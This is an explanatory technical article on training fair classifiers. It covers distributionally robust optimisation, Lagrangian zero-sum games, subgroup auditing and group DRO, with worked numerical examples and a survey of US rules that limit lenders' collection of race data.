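# Distributionally robust optimisation, zero-sum games and soft group assignment as ways to train fair classifiers

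## Group fairness, missing group labels and the training problem

Group fairness requires a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to perform evenly across protected groups, which are sets of people who differ in an attribute such as race or sex. Ordinary training can produce a classifier that serves a small group badly, and three families of methods try to prevent this. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains the model on whichever distribution of people, from a stated set of distributions, it handles worst. Methods based on zero-sum games train the model against an opponent that penalises unfairness. Soft group assignment replaces an uncertain group label with a probability of belonging to each group. Which methods a developer can use depends largely on what they know about people's group membership.

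### Average loss and small groups

A binary classifier takes a person's recorded features, such as income and payment history, and returns a positive or negative prediction, for instance that a loan applicant will or will not repay. To train one, developers collect past cases with known outcomes, choose a family of models with adjustable parameters (written θ), and search for the parameter values whose predictions fit those cases best. A loss function gives each prediction a number, which is higher for worse predictions. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. Developers usually train with a smoother substitute, because an error count changes in jumps and gives a step-by-step search no slope to follow. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default in machine learning, means training a model to minimise its average loss on the training data.

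Suppose the training data contain 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the developer has two candidate models. Model 1 errs on 10% of group A and 40% of group B, for a total of 90 + 40 = 130 errors, or 13% overall. Model 2 errs on 15% of group A and 20% of group B, for a total of 135 + 20 = 155 errors, or 15.5% overall. A developer who follows ERM chooses model 1 because it makes fewer errors overall, even though it errs on 40% of group B.

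ERM selects model 1 because group A is larger, not because of any prejudice in the calculation. The average weights each group by its size, so a one-point change in group A's error rate moves the overall rate by 0.9 points, while the same change in group B's moves it by 0.1. Model 2 makes 20 fewer errors than model 1 in group B but 45 more in group A, and ERM counts only the net increase of 25. More data of the same kind would not help. With 90,000 people in A and 10,000 in B, and the same error rates, model 1 still has the lower overall error rate.

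### Equal rates and the worst-off group

One remedy is to require some rate to be equal across groups. Fairness criteria differ in which rate they use. Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate, regardless of true outcomes. If half of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan, a lender who predicted every case correctly would violate demographic parity.

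Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people who receive a positive prediction, so in lending, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of truly negative people who receive a positive prediction. Hardt and colleagues (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds as independence of prediction and group given the true outcome. They pointed out that a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies equalized odds but may violate demographic parity.

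The other remedy is to minimise the worst-group loss, which is the average loss of the group for which the model does worst, without requiring equality between groups. Some researchers trace this aim to the political philosophy of John Rawls. If loss is measured by error rate, the worst-group loss is 40% for model 1 and 20% for model 2, so a developer with this aim would choose model 2 despite its lower average accuracy.

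Equal error rates and a low worst-group loss are different goals. A third model that errs on 25% of each group has equal error rates, yet both groups do worse than under model 2. If fairness is about how people fare, it is hard to see what group B has gained. A defender of parity can reply that a gap between groups is sometimes wrong in itself, or that a law sometimes forbids it, whatever the error rates are.

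The parity criteria also depend on whether errors are false positives or false negatives, and an error rate counts both together. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, all of model 1's errors are false positives, and model 2 makes only false positives in group A and only false negatives in group B.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
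| Error rate | 10% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Positive predictions | 60% | 90% | 65% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 80% | 30% | 0% |

Model 1 now meets equality of opportunity exactly, and model 2 misses it by 40 points. This criterion therefore selects model 1, as ERM does, whereas worst-group loss selects model 2. Neither model comes near demographic parity or equalized odds. In group B, model 1 lends to 40 members who will default, while model 2 turns away 20 who would have repaid. Which model treats the group better depends on how these errors affect people, which cannot be settled mathematically. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) leaves the choice of criterion to experts in the field of application, and cites work in which demographic parity had undesirable long-term effects.

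### The constrained training problem

A developer who wants equal rates can correct a finished classifier, for example by setting a different approval threshold for each group. This is simple, but as Wang and colleagues note, the result may be less accurate than it need be, and the developer has to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision. The alternative is to put fairness into training as a constraint on ERM:

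minimise f(θ) subject to g_j(θ) ≤ 0 for every group j

f(θ) is the average loss over everyone, so without the constraints the problem is ERM. Each constraint function g_j(θ) is an average over the members of group j alone, and a positive value means a violation. For demographic parity, g_j(θ) is group j's rate of positive predictions minus the overall rate. An upper limit is enough to enforce parity because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so if no group's rate exceeds it, every group's rate must equal it.

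For true positive rates the constraint runs the other way, since the worry is a group whose rate is too low:

g_j(θ) = TPR(θ) − TPR_j(θ) − α ≤ 0

TPR(θ) is the true positive rate over all the data, TPR_j(θ) is the rate in group j, and α is the slack, the amount by which a group's rate may fall below the overall rate. In the table above, model 2 approves 480 of the 500 truly positive people, a rate of 96%, but the rate in group B is 60%. With α = 0.05, g_B = 0.96 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.31, so the model fails. For model 1, both constraint functions equal −0.05, so it passes. For equalized odds, the developer adds a constraint that no group's false positive rate exceed the overall rate, which gives two constraints per group.

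A slack of five points can allow a much larger gap between groups, because the large group dominates the overall rate. In the same population, with α = 0.05, group B's true positive rate cannot fall below about 94% if group A's is 100%. But if group B's is 100%, group A's can fall to 50%, because the overall rate is then 55%, only five points higher. The constraint therefore protects the small group more tightly than the large one, which may be what a developer wants.

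Researchers often solve the constrained problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are two calculations. One chooses θ to make f(θ) + Σ λ_j g_j(θ) small, and the other chooses the non-negative numbers λ_j to make the same sum large. Each λ_j is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating constraint j, so the second player gains by raising λ_j when the model violates that constraint. Minimising worst-group loss is also a zero-sum game, but its second player chooses a group instead of multipliers.

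In distributionally robust optimisation the opponent chooses a whole distribution of people, from a collection that the developer fixes beforehand:

minimise over θ the maximum, over q in the uncertainty set, of the average loss under q

The uncertainty set is often a ball, meaning every distribution within some distance of the observed data. If the set instead contains only the distributions of group A and group B, the robust loss is exactly the worst-group loss. A larger set covers more possible harms but tends to lower average accuracy, so the developer's choice of set matters a good deal.

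### Three states of knowledge about groups

Both g_j(θ) and a group's loss are averages over the group's members, so computing them requires knowing who those members are.

If the developer knows everyone's true group, they can calculate the averages directly from the data. The remaining problems are optimisation and whether the result holds for new people. However, only the listed groups are protected. Group B's 20% error rate under model 2 could be the average of a 10% rate for 80 people and a 60% rate for the other 20. Wang and colleagues warn that people at the intersection of several groups may be harmed in this way even when every constraint holds, and that where to draw the group boundaries is contested.

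A developer with no group information cannot apply a parity constraint, because it requires averages over each group. The developer can still aim for a low worst-group loss, because an uncertainty set can be wide enough to contain every possible group above a certain size.

In the remaining case, the developer has a noisy group label for each person, a recorded or inferred membership that may be wrong. Treating these labels as true, the obvious approach, can misstate a group's error rate. Suppose that 50 typical members of group A and 50 typical members of group B have had their labels swapped. Under model 1, the recorded group B then contains 50 true members with an error rate of 40% and 50 members of group A with an error rate of 10%. Its measured error rate is 25%, while the true group's is still 40%. To do better, the developer needs some knowledge of the labelling errors. One source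 is an auxiliary dataset, a second dataset that links true groups to noisy labels or proxies but lacks the outcomes of interest.

### Why group labels are missing or wrong

In some fields the law forbids asking people which group they belong to. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of US lenders, who may not collect race and ethnicity from applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans. The ban is in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it survived the regulation's overhaul in 2026. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, as the text stood at the end of August, a creditor still may not generally ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A lender may ask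 in order to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer, or to decide who is eligible for certain special-purpose credit programmes. For mortgages a lender must ask. Small-business lenders must begin collecting the data on 1 January 2028, according to *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*, a note by the law firm Cooley.

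The legal pressure to measure disparities, however, weakened in 2026. Disparate impact is the doctrine that a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. Regulation B had recognised it since 1977. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule the CFPB published in April, reversed that position and declared that the Act does not authorise such liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, the congressional audit office. The Fair Housing Act is a separate statute, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. A lender offering car loans or credit cards still cannot ask about race, but it now faces less legal risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if its model serves one race badly.

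This may not last, because the rule is being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a suit in federal court on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second suit against the rule. News coverage up to early December reports no ruling in the case.

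In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation also limits the collection of data that reveal characteristics such as ethnic origin, religious belief or trade union membership (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*).

People also decline to answer. Under the CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003*, the instructions for collecting mortgage data, lenders must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex but cannot require them to answer, so gaps appear even where asking is compulsory. Kallus and colleagues report that US health insurers and providers lack race and ethnicity data on most of their members and patients, partly because collection is expensive and patients fear discrimination. Job applicants in a field dominated by the other sex may leave the question about sex blank for fear of discrimination too.

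When a person's group is not recorded, analysts often infer it. They may estimate race from surname and address, use postcode as a proxy for social class, or run a separate classifier on photographs to guess gender. Each method puts some people in the wrong group. Answers that people give themselves can also be wrong, either because they are out of date or because the respondent chose not to be truthful about, for example, religion or sexual orientation. Such misreporting is unlikely to be random. If respondents tend to give the answer that society prefers, the records will undercount the stigmatised group, which is the one that most needs checking.

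## Parity constraints solved as a zero-sum game

Even when a developer knows everyone's true group, ordinary training software cannot directly find the most accurate classifier that meets the parity constraints. It takes examples, each with a correct answer and a weight, and searches for the classifier with the smallest weighted loss. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones that differ only in how heavily they penalise each mistake. Their method needs group labels only during training, an advantage over setting a separate threshold for each group afterwards, which also needs them when the classifier makes decisions.

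### The moves of the game

The costs come from the Lagrangian, the sum that the two players contest:

L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σ λ_k g_k(h)

Here err(h) is the error rate of classifier h on the training data. The learner picks h to lower L, and the opponent sets the multipliers λ_k to raise it. Agarwal and colleagues keep each group's rate within the slack of the overall rate by using two constraints per group, one for rates that are too high and one for rates that are too low.

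An opponent with unlimited multipliers could make the penalty for any violation infinite, so the learner would have to meet every constraint. But the algorithm needs a bounded game, so Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number C, which allows small violations.

The opponent moves first in each round. It keeps a score s_k for each constraint, starting at zero, and converts the scores into multipliers:

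λ_k = C · exp(s_k) / (1 + Σ exp(s_j))

Most of the cap goes to constraints with high scores. The 1 in the denominator keeps the sum of the multipliers below the cap, so they can all fall towards zero if the learner meets every constraint by a margin.

The learner then plays its best response, the classifier that minimises L at these multipliers. Every g_k is built from averages of predictions, so the penalty splits into an amount per person. For demographic parity, the cost of a positive prediction for a member of group a changes by

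λ_a / p_a − Σ λ_b

where p_a is the group's share of the data, λ_a is its multiplier for too high a rate minus its multiplier for too low a rate, and the sum runs over all groups. Dividing by p_a makes the change larger in small groups, where each member has more influence on the group's rate. Finding the cheapest classifier is now a cost-sensitive classification problem, meaning one in which every possible mistake has its own price, and standard software for weighted examples can attempt it.

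After the learner's move, the opponent adds η g_k(h) to each constraint's score, where η is the step size. Because the scores appear in an exponent, this multiplies each constraint's weight by exp(η g_k(h)), so the rule is called exponentiated gradient. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a tolerance ν by departing from its average play. It returns a randomised classifier, which picks one of the learner's past classifiers at random for each prediction.

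### Three rounds with numbers

This example uses the earlier population of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, with models 1 and 2 as the only available classifiers. Group B's rate of positive predictions is 27 points above the overall rate under model 1 (90% against 63%) and 31.5 points below it under model 2 (30% against 61.5%). Let C = 1 and η = 2, with no slack.

In round 1 all scores are zero and each of the four multipliers is 0.2. The penalties for rates that are too high and too low cancel, so the learner compares models by error rate alone and plays model 1, the same choice as under ERM. The opponent then raises group B's "too high" score to 2 × 0.27 = 0.54 and lowers its "too low" score to −0.54.

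In round 2 these scores give multipliers of 0.324 and 0.110, a net 0.214 against positive predictions in group B. The penalty for approving a member of group B rises by 1.95, while for group A it falls by 0.22. The penalty for refusing a member of group B who would repay is still 1, so refusing them now carries a lower penalty than approving them. The learner therefore switches to model 2. This change overshoots, lowering the "too high" score to 0.54 − 0.63 = −0.09, and the learner returns to model 1 in round 3.

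| Round | Net multiplier on group B | L for model 1 | L for model 2 | Learner plays | Group B's average rate minus overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.155 | Model 1 | +27 points |
| 2 | 0.214 | 0.188 | 0.087 | Model 2 | −2.25 points |
| 3 | −0.036 | 0.120 | 0.166 | Model 1 | +7.5 points |

After 13 rounds, the learner has played model 1 seven times and model 2 six times. A classifier that uses model 1 with probability 7/13 and model 2 otherwise approves 62.3% of each group and misclassifies 14.2% of people. It meets demographic parity exactly, although neither model comes close alone, and its error rate is only about 1.2 percentage points higher than model 1's.

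### Why average play approaches an equilibrium

The learner in this example never settles on one model. What settles is the average of its choices, and the reason lies in the opponent's regret. Regret is the difference between what the opponent could have collected with the best fixed multipliers, chosen with hindsight, and what it did collect. Exponentiated gradient is a no-regret rule, which means that the average regret per round can be made as small as one likes by playing long enough with a suitable step size. After T rounds it is at most

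R = C ln(K + 1) / (ηT) + ηρ²C

where K is the number of constraints and ρ is the largest value, positive or negative, that any classifier can give to any g_k.

Write Q for the learner's average play and λ̄ for the average multipliers. Then for any multipliers λ within the cap and any classifier h,

L(Q, λ) − R ≤ average of L(h_t, λ_t) over the rounds ≤ L(h, λ̄)

The first inequality restates the regret bound. The second holds because the learner played the classifier with the lowest loss in every round, so no fixed classifier could have had a lower average loss. Together they imply that neither player can gain more than R by switching from its average play, which is the definition of an approximate equilibrium.

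With η = ν/(2ρ²C), the algorithm reaches tolerance ν within 4ρ²C² ln(K + 1)/ν² rounds. This worst-case bound can be very loose. For the two models and ν = 0.01, it is about 6,400 rounds, but the 13 rounds above, which used a much larger step, reduced the possible gain to about 0.002.

### What the guarantee says and assumes

Agarwal and colleagues prove two bounds for a randomised classifier Q at a ν-approximate equilibrium. Both hold with high probability for new people from the same population. For most families of classifiers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they read:

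- err(Q) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + a term that shrinks like 1/√n
- violation of constraint k ≤ permitted slack + (1 + 2ν)/C + terms that shrink like 1/√n_j

Q* is the most accurate randomised classifier that meets the constraints on the whole population, n is the number of training examples, and n_j is the number of examples in the jth set of people that the constraints average over.

The term (1 + 2ν)/C comes from the cap C. Suppose Q exceeds the slack on some constraint by v. The opponent could put its whole cap on that constraint, which would make L equal to err(Q) + Cv. At a ν-approximate equilibrium this is at most err(Q*) + 2ν, and two error rates differ by at most 1, so Cv cannot exceed 1 + 2ν. With C = 1, as in the worked example, the bound therefore guarantees nothing, and the exact parity there was luck. C = 100 would keep this part of the violation to about one percentage point, but the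 bound on the number of rounds grows with C², so it would be 10,000 times as high. If the developer sets C and ν so that the errors they introduce shrink at the same rate as the statistical terms, the bound on rounds grows with the square of n.

The proof assumes that every cost-sensitive call returns the exact minimiser. Finding it is computationally hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers, and in practice developers use logistic regression or decision trees and hope to come close. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, prove that if each call misses the minimum by at most τ, the distance from equilibrium grows by at most τ. They set C to 20 in most of their tests, and at that value the binary theorem allows a violation of about five percentage points beyond the slack.

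The bounds also require enough data in each group. For demographic parity, the statistical term for group B, with 100 members, is three times the term for group A, with 900. Equalized odds divides each group again by true outcome, so the smallest of these cells determines how strong the guarantee is. The developer must increase the slack in training to cover sampling error, because a classifier that is fair in the population might otherwise fail the constraints on the sample.

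The calculations treat the recorded groups as correct. Agarwal and colleagues left training without group labels as an open problem, and Wang, Guo and colleagues later developed a version of the game that uses soft group assignments.

### Results on data, and extensions to more classes and constraints

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of between 7,918 and 60,420 people. The tasks were to predict who had a high income, who would reoffend, who would pass the US bar exam and, from a Dutch census, who had a prestigious occupation. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees on 75% of each dataset and measured error and disparity on the rest. They compared the method with an unconstrained classifier, the threshold correction of Hardt and colleagues, and two ways of altering the training data, which were reweighting examples and relabelling people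 near the decision boundary.

The reduction matched or beat every competing method, within statistical uncertainty. Threshold correction brought disparities close to zero but sometimes made more errors than the reduction did at a similar disparity. Reweighting often left a substantial disparity, and another method often achieved both lower error and lower disparity than relabelling. Most of the methods could reduce disparity sharply with little loss of accuracy, although errors rose noticeably on the Dutch data. For a fair comparison, the researchers let every method use the protected attribute when making decisions. The experiment therefore did not measure how well the reduction performs without that attribute, although not needing it is one of the reduction's main advantages.

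The original algorithm handles two outcomes and usually one fairness definition at a time. Boubekraoui and colleagues extended it to several classes and several definitions. Their version of demographic parity requires every group to receive every class at the overall rate, so nobody has to decide which class is favourable. With two groups and five classes, demographic parity requires 20 inequalities and equalized odds requires 100, for a total of 120 when both are imposed. The iteration bound grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints, K, so going from 4 constraints to 120 triples the bound if C and ρ stay the same.

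With logistic regression as the base, the extended method reduced disparity on all seven multi-class datasets and on every measure, by up to 92%. Predictive performance stayed close to that of plain logistic regression except on the two datasets with the most classes, where it fell somewhat. Training took 6 to 10 seconds instead of 2.

Experiments on three binary datasets show why a developer might want several constraints at once. On the income data, enforcing demographic parity alone widened the gap in true positive rates and a combined gap in true and false positive rates. Enforcing demographic parity and equalized odds together reduced all three disparities on all three datasets, although a single constraint usually did better on the measure it targeted.

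Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, built a multi-class version for models that learn by gradient descent, including neural networks. They wrote the costs into a smooth loss function and proved that minimising this loss exactly gives the learner's best response. Their opponent adds violations directly to the multipliers, so the distance from equilibrium grows with the square root of K, whereas with exponentiated gradient it grows only with the square root of log K. On four datasets, three of them with four or more classes, the method generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than four earlier methods for training fair classifiers. Zhang and colleagues left Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm out of the comparison because it handles only binary tasks, so the size of any improvement over it is unknown.

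### Neural networks and the proxy-Lagrangian game

The theory is harder to apply to neural networks because their loss is non-convex, so a step-by-step search can stop at a poor solution that no small change improves. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that, with a non-convex loss, the Lagrangian game may have no equilibrium in which the learner plays a single model, and training can oscillate without end. Randomising over models restores an equilibrium, because the expected value of L is linear in the probabilities that the learner gives to its models. But the proof that the algorithm finds this equilibrium assumes that the learner comes close to the best response, which gradient descent on a neural network does not guarantee.

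The constraints are also hard to enforce with gradient descent, because a rate, like an error count, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Replacing the count with a smooth curve that runs from 0 for very low scores to 1 for very high ones gives a usable gradient, but a model can then satisfy the smoothed constraint while violating the original. For example, if a model scores everyone in group A just above the approval threshold and everyone in group B just below it, the smooth rate is about 50% in both groups, even though the model approves all of group A and none of group B.

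Cotter and colleagues use the smooth version only where the slope is needed. The players now have different aims:

- learner minimises loss(θ) + Σ λ_k g̃_k(θ), where g̃_k is a smooth proxy for the constraint
- opponent maximises Σ λ_k g_k(θ), where g_k uses the true rate

In the example above, the opponent would measure a gap of 100 percentage points and keep raising the multipliers, although the proxy gap is close to zero. The learner would follow the gradients of the proxies, weighted by multipliers that reflect the true rates.

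This proxy-Lagrangian game is not zero-sum, because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. Finding a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is in general computationally intractable, but Cotter and colleagues show that a weaker equilibrium is enough. To reach it, the opponent must keep its swap regret low, which is a stricter standard than low ordinary regret. Swap regret is low if the opponent could have gained little by replacing one choice with another in every round where it made that choice. The resulting randomised classifier nearly meets the true constraints. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) compares its accuracy only with that of the best model that satisfies the proxy constraints, so the accuracy guarantee is weaker than the one for the zero-sum game. If the proxies are stricter than the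 true rates, that model may be rather inaccurate.

Either game may leave the developer with hundreds of networks to store. Cotter and colleagues showed that a small linear programme can reweight the networks so that at most m + 1 have a positive probability, where m is the number of constraints. The result is no worse than an equal mixture of all the networks.

They also warn about defining slack as a ratio. If each group's false positive rate may reach 125% of the overall rate, the learner can loosen the constraint by raising the overall rate, which creates an incentive to make more false positives. A fixed margin in percentage points reduces this incentive.

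### Opponents that search for subgroups

These constraints protect only the groups that the developer lists. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a population split evenly and independently by race and by sex, and a classifier that approves exactly the black men and the white women. The classifier approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex, but it refuses every black woman and every white man.

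Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes already define 2^18 groups, about 262,000, and an opponent with a multiplier for each would be hopelessly slow. Nor can a developer protect every conceivable subgroup, since the people a classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect every subgroup that a chosen class of rules can describe, such as all combinations of attributes or all linear thresholds on them. A classifier passes if, for every such subgroup,

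(subgroup's share of the population) × (gap between its rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

Multiplying a subgroup's gap by its share of the population keeps the test reliable on limited data, but it also weakens the protection of small groups. A subgroup with 1% of the population and a gap of 50 percentage points scores 0.005, the same as a subgroup with half the population and a gap of one point.

The opponent, which Kearns and colleagues call the Auditor, must find the subgroup with the worst violation without checking subgroups one by one. They prove that this is essentially the problem of learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the classifier approves half the population and the product of some subgroup's size and gap is γ, then either membership or non-membership of that subgroup predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ.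 Conversely, a rule with that accuracy identifies a subgroup whose product is at least γ/2. In the gerrymandered example, black men are a quarter of the population and have a gap of 50 points, so their product is 1/8. The rule "approved if a black man" matches the classifier's decision for 75% of people.

Such learning problems are computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple classes of rules, so the equivalence means that checking a finished classifier is hard too. The algorithms of Kearns and colleagues assume an auditing oracle, a procedure that always finds the worst subgroup, but in practice the researchers replace it with an ordinary learning method. One algorithm provably comes close to equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps. The one they implemented is simpler and faster per step, but is proven to converge only in the limit. In it, both players use fictitious play,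 each responding to the average of the other's past moves.

With linear regression as the stand-in oracle, classifiers trained on US data about communities and crime approximately equalised false positive rates across all subgroups defined by linear thresholds on 18 protected attributes. Their error rate was still better than a trivial classifier's. However, a stand-in oracle can miss a subgroup, so an audit that finds no violation does not prove that none exists.

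Kearns and colleagues found similar violations in practice, in classifiers trained on real data with standard methods. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also reports that several common fairness algorithms often satisfy constraints on single attributes but violate them at intersections.

### Randomised decisions about people

The guarantees apply to a lottery over classifiers, so two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and a lender would struggle to explain the refusal. In the worked example, 20 members of group B would repay a loan but would be approved only under model 1. The lottery gives each of them a 54% chance of approval, whereas all 20 would be refused under model 2 alone.

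The timing of the draw also matters. The two groups have equal approval rates only on average over the draws, so a lender that drew one model each month and used it for everyone would violate demographic parity every month, by 27 points in one direction or 31.5 in the other.

To get a single classifier instead of a mixture, Zhang and colleagues fix the multipliers at their average and train once more. In the two-model example, this selects model 1 and restores the full gap of 27 points, because neither model is fair on its own. Larger families of classifiers usually contain a single classifier closer to the mixture. Agarwal and colleagues tried a grid of multiplier values and kept the single classifiers with the best trade-offs, which performed very much like the randomised ones on test data. But the grid requires too much computation as the number of groups grows. With four groups, it has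 three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

Equal group rates guarantee little to any one person, even when the classifier is not randomised. *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) uses the same kind of game to equalise error rates between individuals, with one constraint for each person in the training data. An individual's error rate is an average over many classification tasks, so the method suits settings such as targeted advertising or applications to many schools, but is of little use to someone who faces a single mortgage decision.

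### Constraints met in training but missed on new data

A constraint that holds on the training data can fail on new applicants by chance alone. Suppose a classifier's true positive rate in group B is 80% in the population. In a sample with 50 truly positive members of that group, the measured rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, which is more than many developers would allow as slack. Training increases the risk of failure because the learner searches for classifiers that satisfy the constraints on this particular sample.

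The game can have no effect on very flexible models. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-10 neural network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The difference between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for the error rate. Their analysis considers models that classify every training example correctly, as large networks often can. Such a model satisfies equalized odds on the training data, so the opponent has no violation to penalise and the learner faces the same problem as under ERM. The errors appear only on new people, and the estimates are least reliable for subgroups with few training examples.

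Deng and colleagues respond by changing the loss function to require the correct class to score higher than the alternatives by a margin, which is larger for classes with little data and larger still for the smaller group within a class. Combined with an existing fair-training algorithm, this significantly reduced violations of equalized odds on new data for several datasets. Because the loss still penalises narrow margins, training can keep improving the classifier on small groups after their training errors have reached zero, but the developer has to tune the extra margins by hand.

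## Minimising the loss of the worst-off known group

A developer can protect a small group without requiring equal rates, by minimising the worst-group loss. If L_g(θ) is the average loss of group g, the problem is

minimise over θ the maximum, over groups g, of L_g(θ)

In the running example the answer is model 2. As in the parity game, only training requires group labels.

### The worst group as a distribution and as an opponent

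Suppose the groups made up different shares of the population from those in the data. Write q_g for the new share of group g, so that the shares are non-negative and sum to one. The average loss would then be Σ q_g L_g(θ). A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight falls on the worst group. Therefore

max over g of L_g(θ) = max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

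The right-hand side is a DRO problem whose uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, in any proportions. Under model 1, a population that is half A and half B has an error rate of 25%, and no mixture has an error rate above 40%. Group B's share can range from zero to 100%, but the distribution of people within each group stays as it is in the data.

The same expression describes a zero-sum game in which the opponent chooses the weights q. Because the weights sum to one, the game needs no cap like the C in the parity game. The weights are also never negative, so the learner can use ordinary linear or logistic regression. Diana, Gill and colleagues point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) that an algorithm for equal error rates sometimes has to give people negative weights, which reward errors on them and can turn a convex loss into a non-convex one.

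Researchers took up this problem for different reasons. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) studied how to train one model on data that stay on many separate devices. If owners of expensive phones supply most of the data, the model will suit them and may not suit the wider public. They proposed minimising the loss on the worst mixture of the devices' distributions, and noted that protected groups could take the place of devices. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed a version of group DRO that works for large networks, to stop image and language models from relying on misleading correlations. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) proposed the worst-group loss as a fairness criterion for classifiers, and Diana and colleagues later gave algorithms that provably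 converge.

### Two updates of the weights

The opponent in group DRO uses the exponentiated-gradient rule from the parity game, with group losses in place of constraint violations:

new q_g = q_g · exp(η L_g(θ)) / (sum of the same expression over all groups)

In the earlier population of 900 and 100, with η = 2, the weights start at the groups' shares of the data, so in round 1 the learner solves the ERM problem and plays model 1. Group A's loss of 0.10 multiplies its weight by exp(0.2), or 1.22, and group B's loss of 0.40 multiplies its weight by exp(0.8), or 2.23. After rescaling, group B's weight has risen from 0.100 to 0.168. This is not yet enough to change the learner's choice, so the opponent applies the same factors again and group B's weight reaches 0.269.

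| Round | Weight on group A | Weight on group B | Weighted loss, model 1 | Weighted loss, model 2 | Learner plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.155 | Model 1 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.168 | 0.151 | 0.158 | Model 1 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.181 | 0.163 | Model 2 |

The learner switches to model 2 when group B's weight passes 0.2. It never switches back, because group B has the higher error rate under model 2 as well and its weight keeps growing towards 1. In the parity game, the learner went back and forth between the models. Diana and colleagues' algorithm returns a randomised classifier that picks a round uniformly at random and uses the model chosen in that round. After 40 rounds, it would use model 1 5% of the time and misclassify 21% of group B.

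Computing a best response each round is not possible with a neural network, so Sagawa and colleagues alternate small steps. They draw some examples, raise the weights of those examples' groups according to their losses, and take a gradient step on θ, scaled by the group weights. This adds less than 5% to training time. They found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on whichever group currently had the highest loss, was unstable in some settings.

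### What the method guarantees

Diana and colleagues assume a learning oracle, a procedure that always finds the model with the smallest weighted loss. With K groups and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that after ln K/(2ε²) rounds the worst-group loss is within ε of the lowest that any randomised model in the class can reach. For ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds with two groups and 23,000 with 100 groups. Sagawa and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient steps when the loss is convex, where the error after T steps shrinks like 1/√T.

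When losses are non-convex, there may be no fixed weights for which minimising the weighted loss gives the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points where the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0, whatever weights the developer chooses.

These results concern the training data. For new people, the size of the smallest group limits the guarantee, as in the parity game. The bound of Mohri and colleagues includes a factor that measures how far the protected mixtures are from the mixture in the data. If every mixture is allowed, this factor is the size of the dataset divided by the size of the smallest group. In the running example the factor is 10, so the 1,000 examples give a guarantee about as strong as 100 examples would give an ordinary learner.

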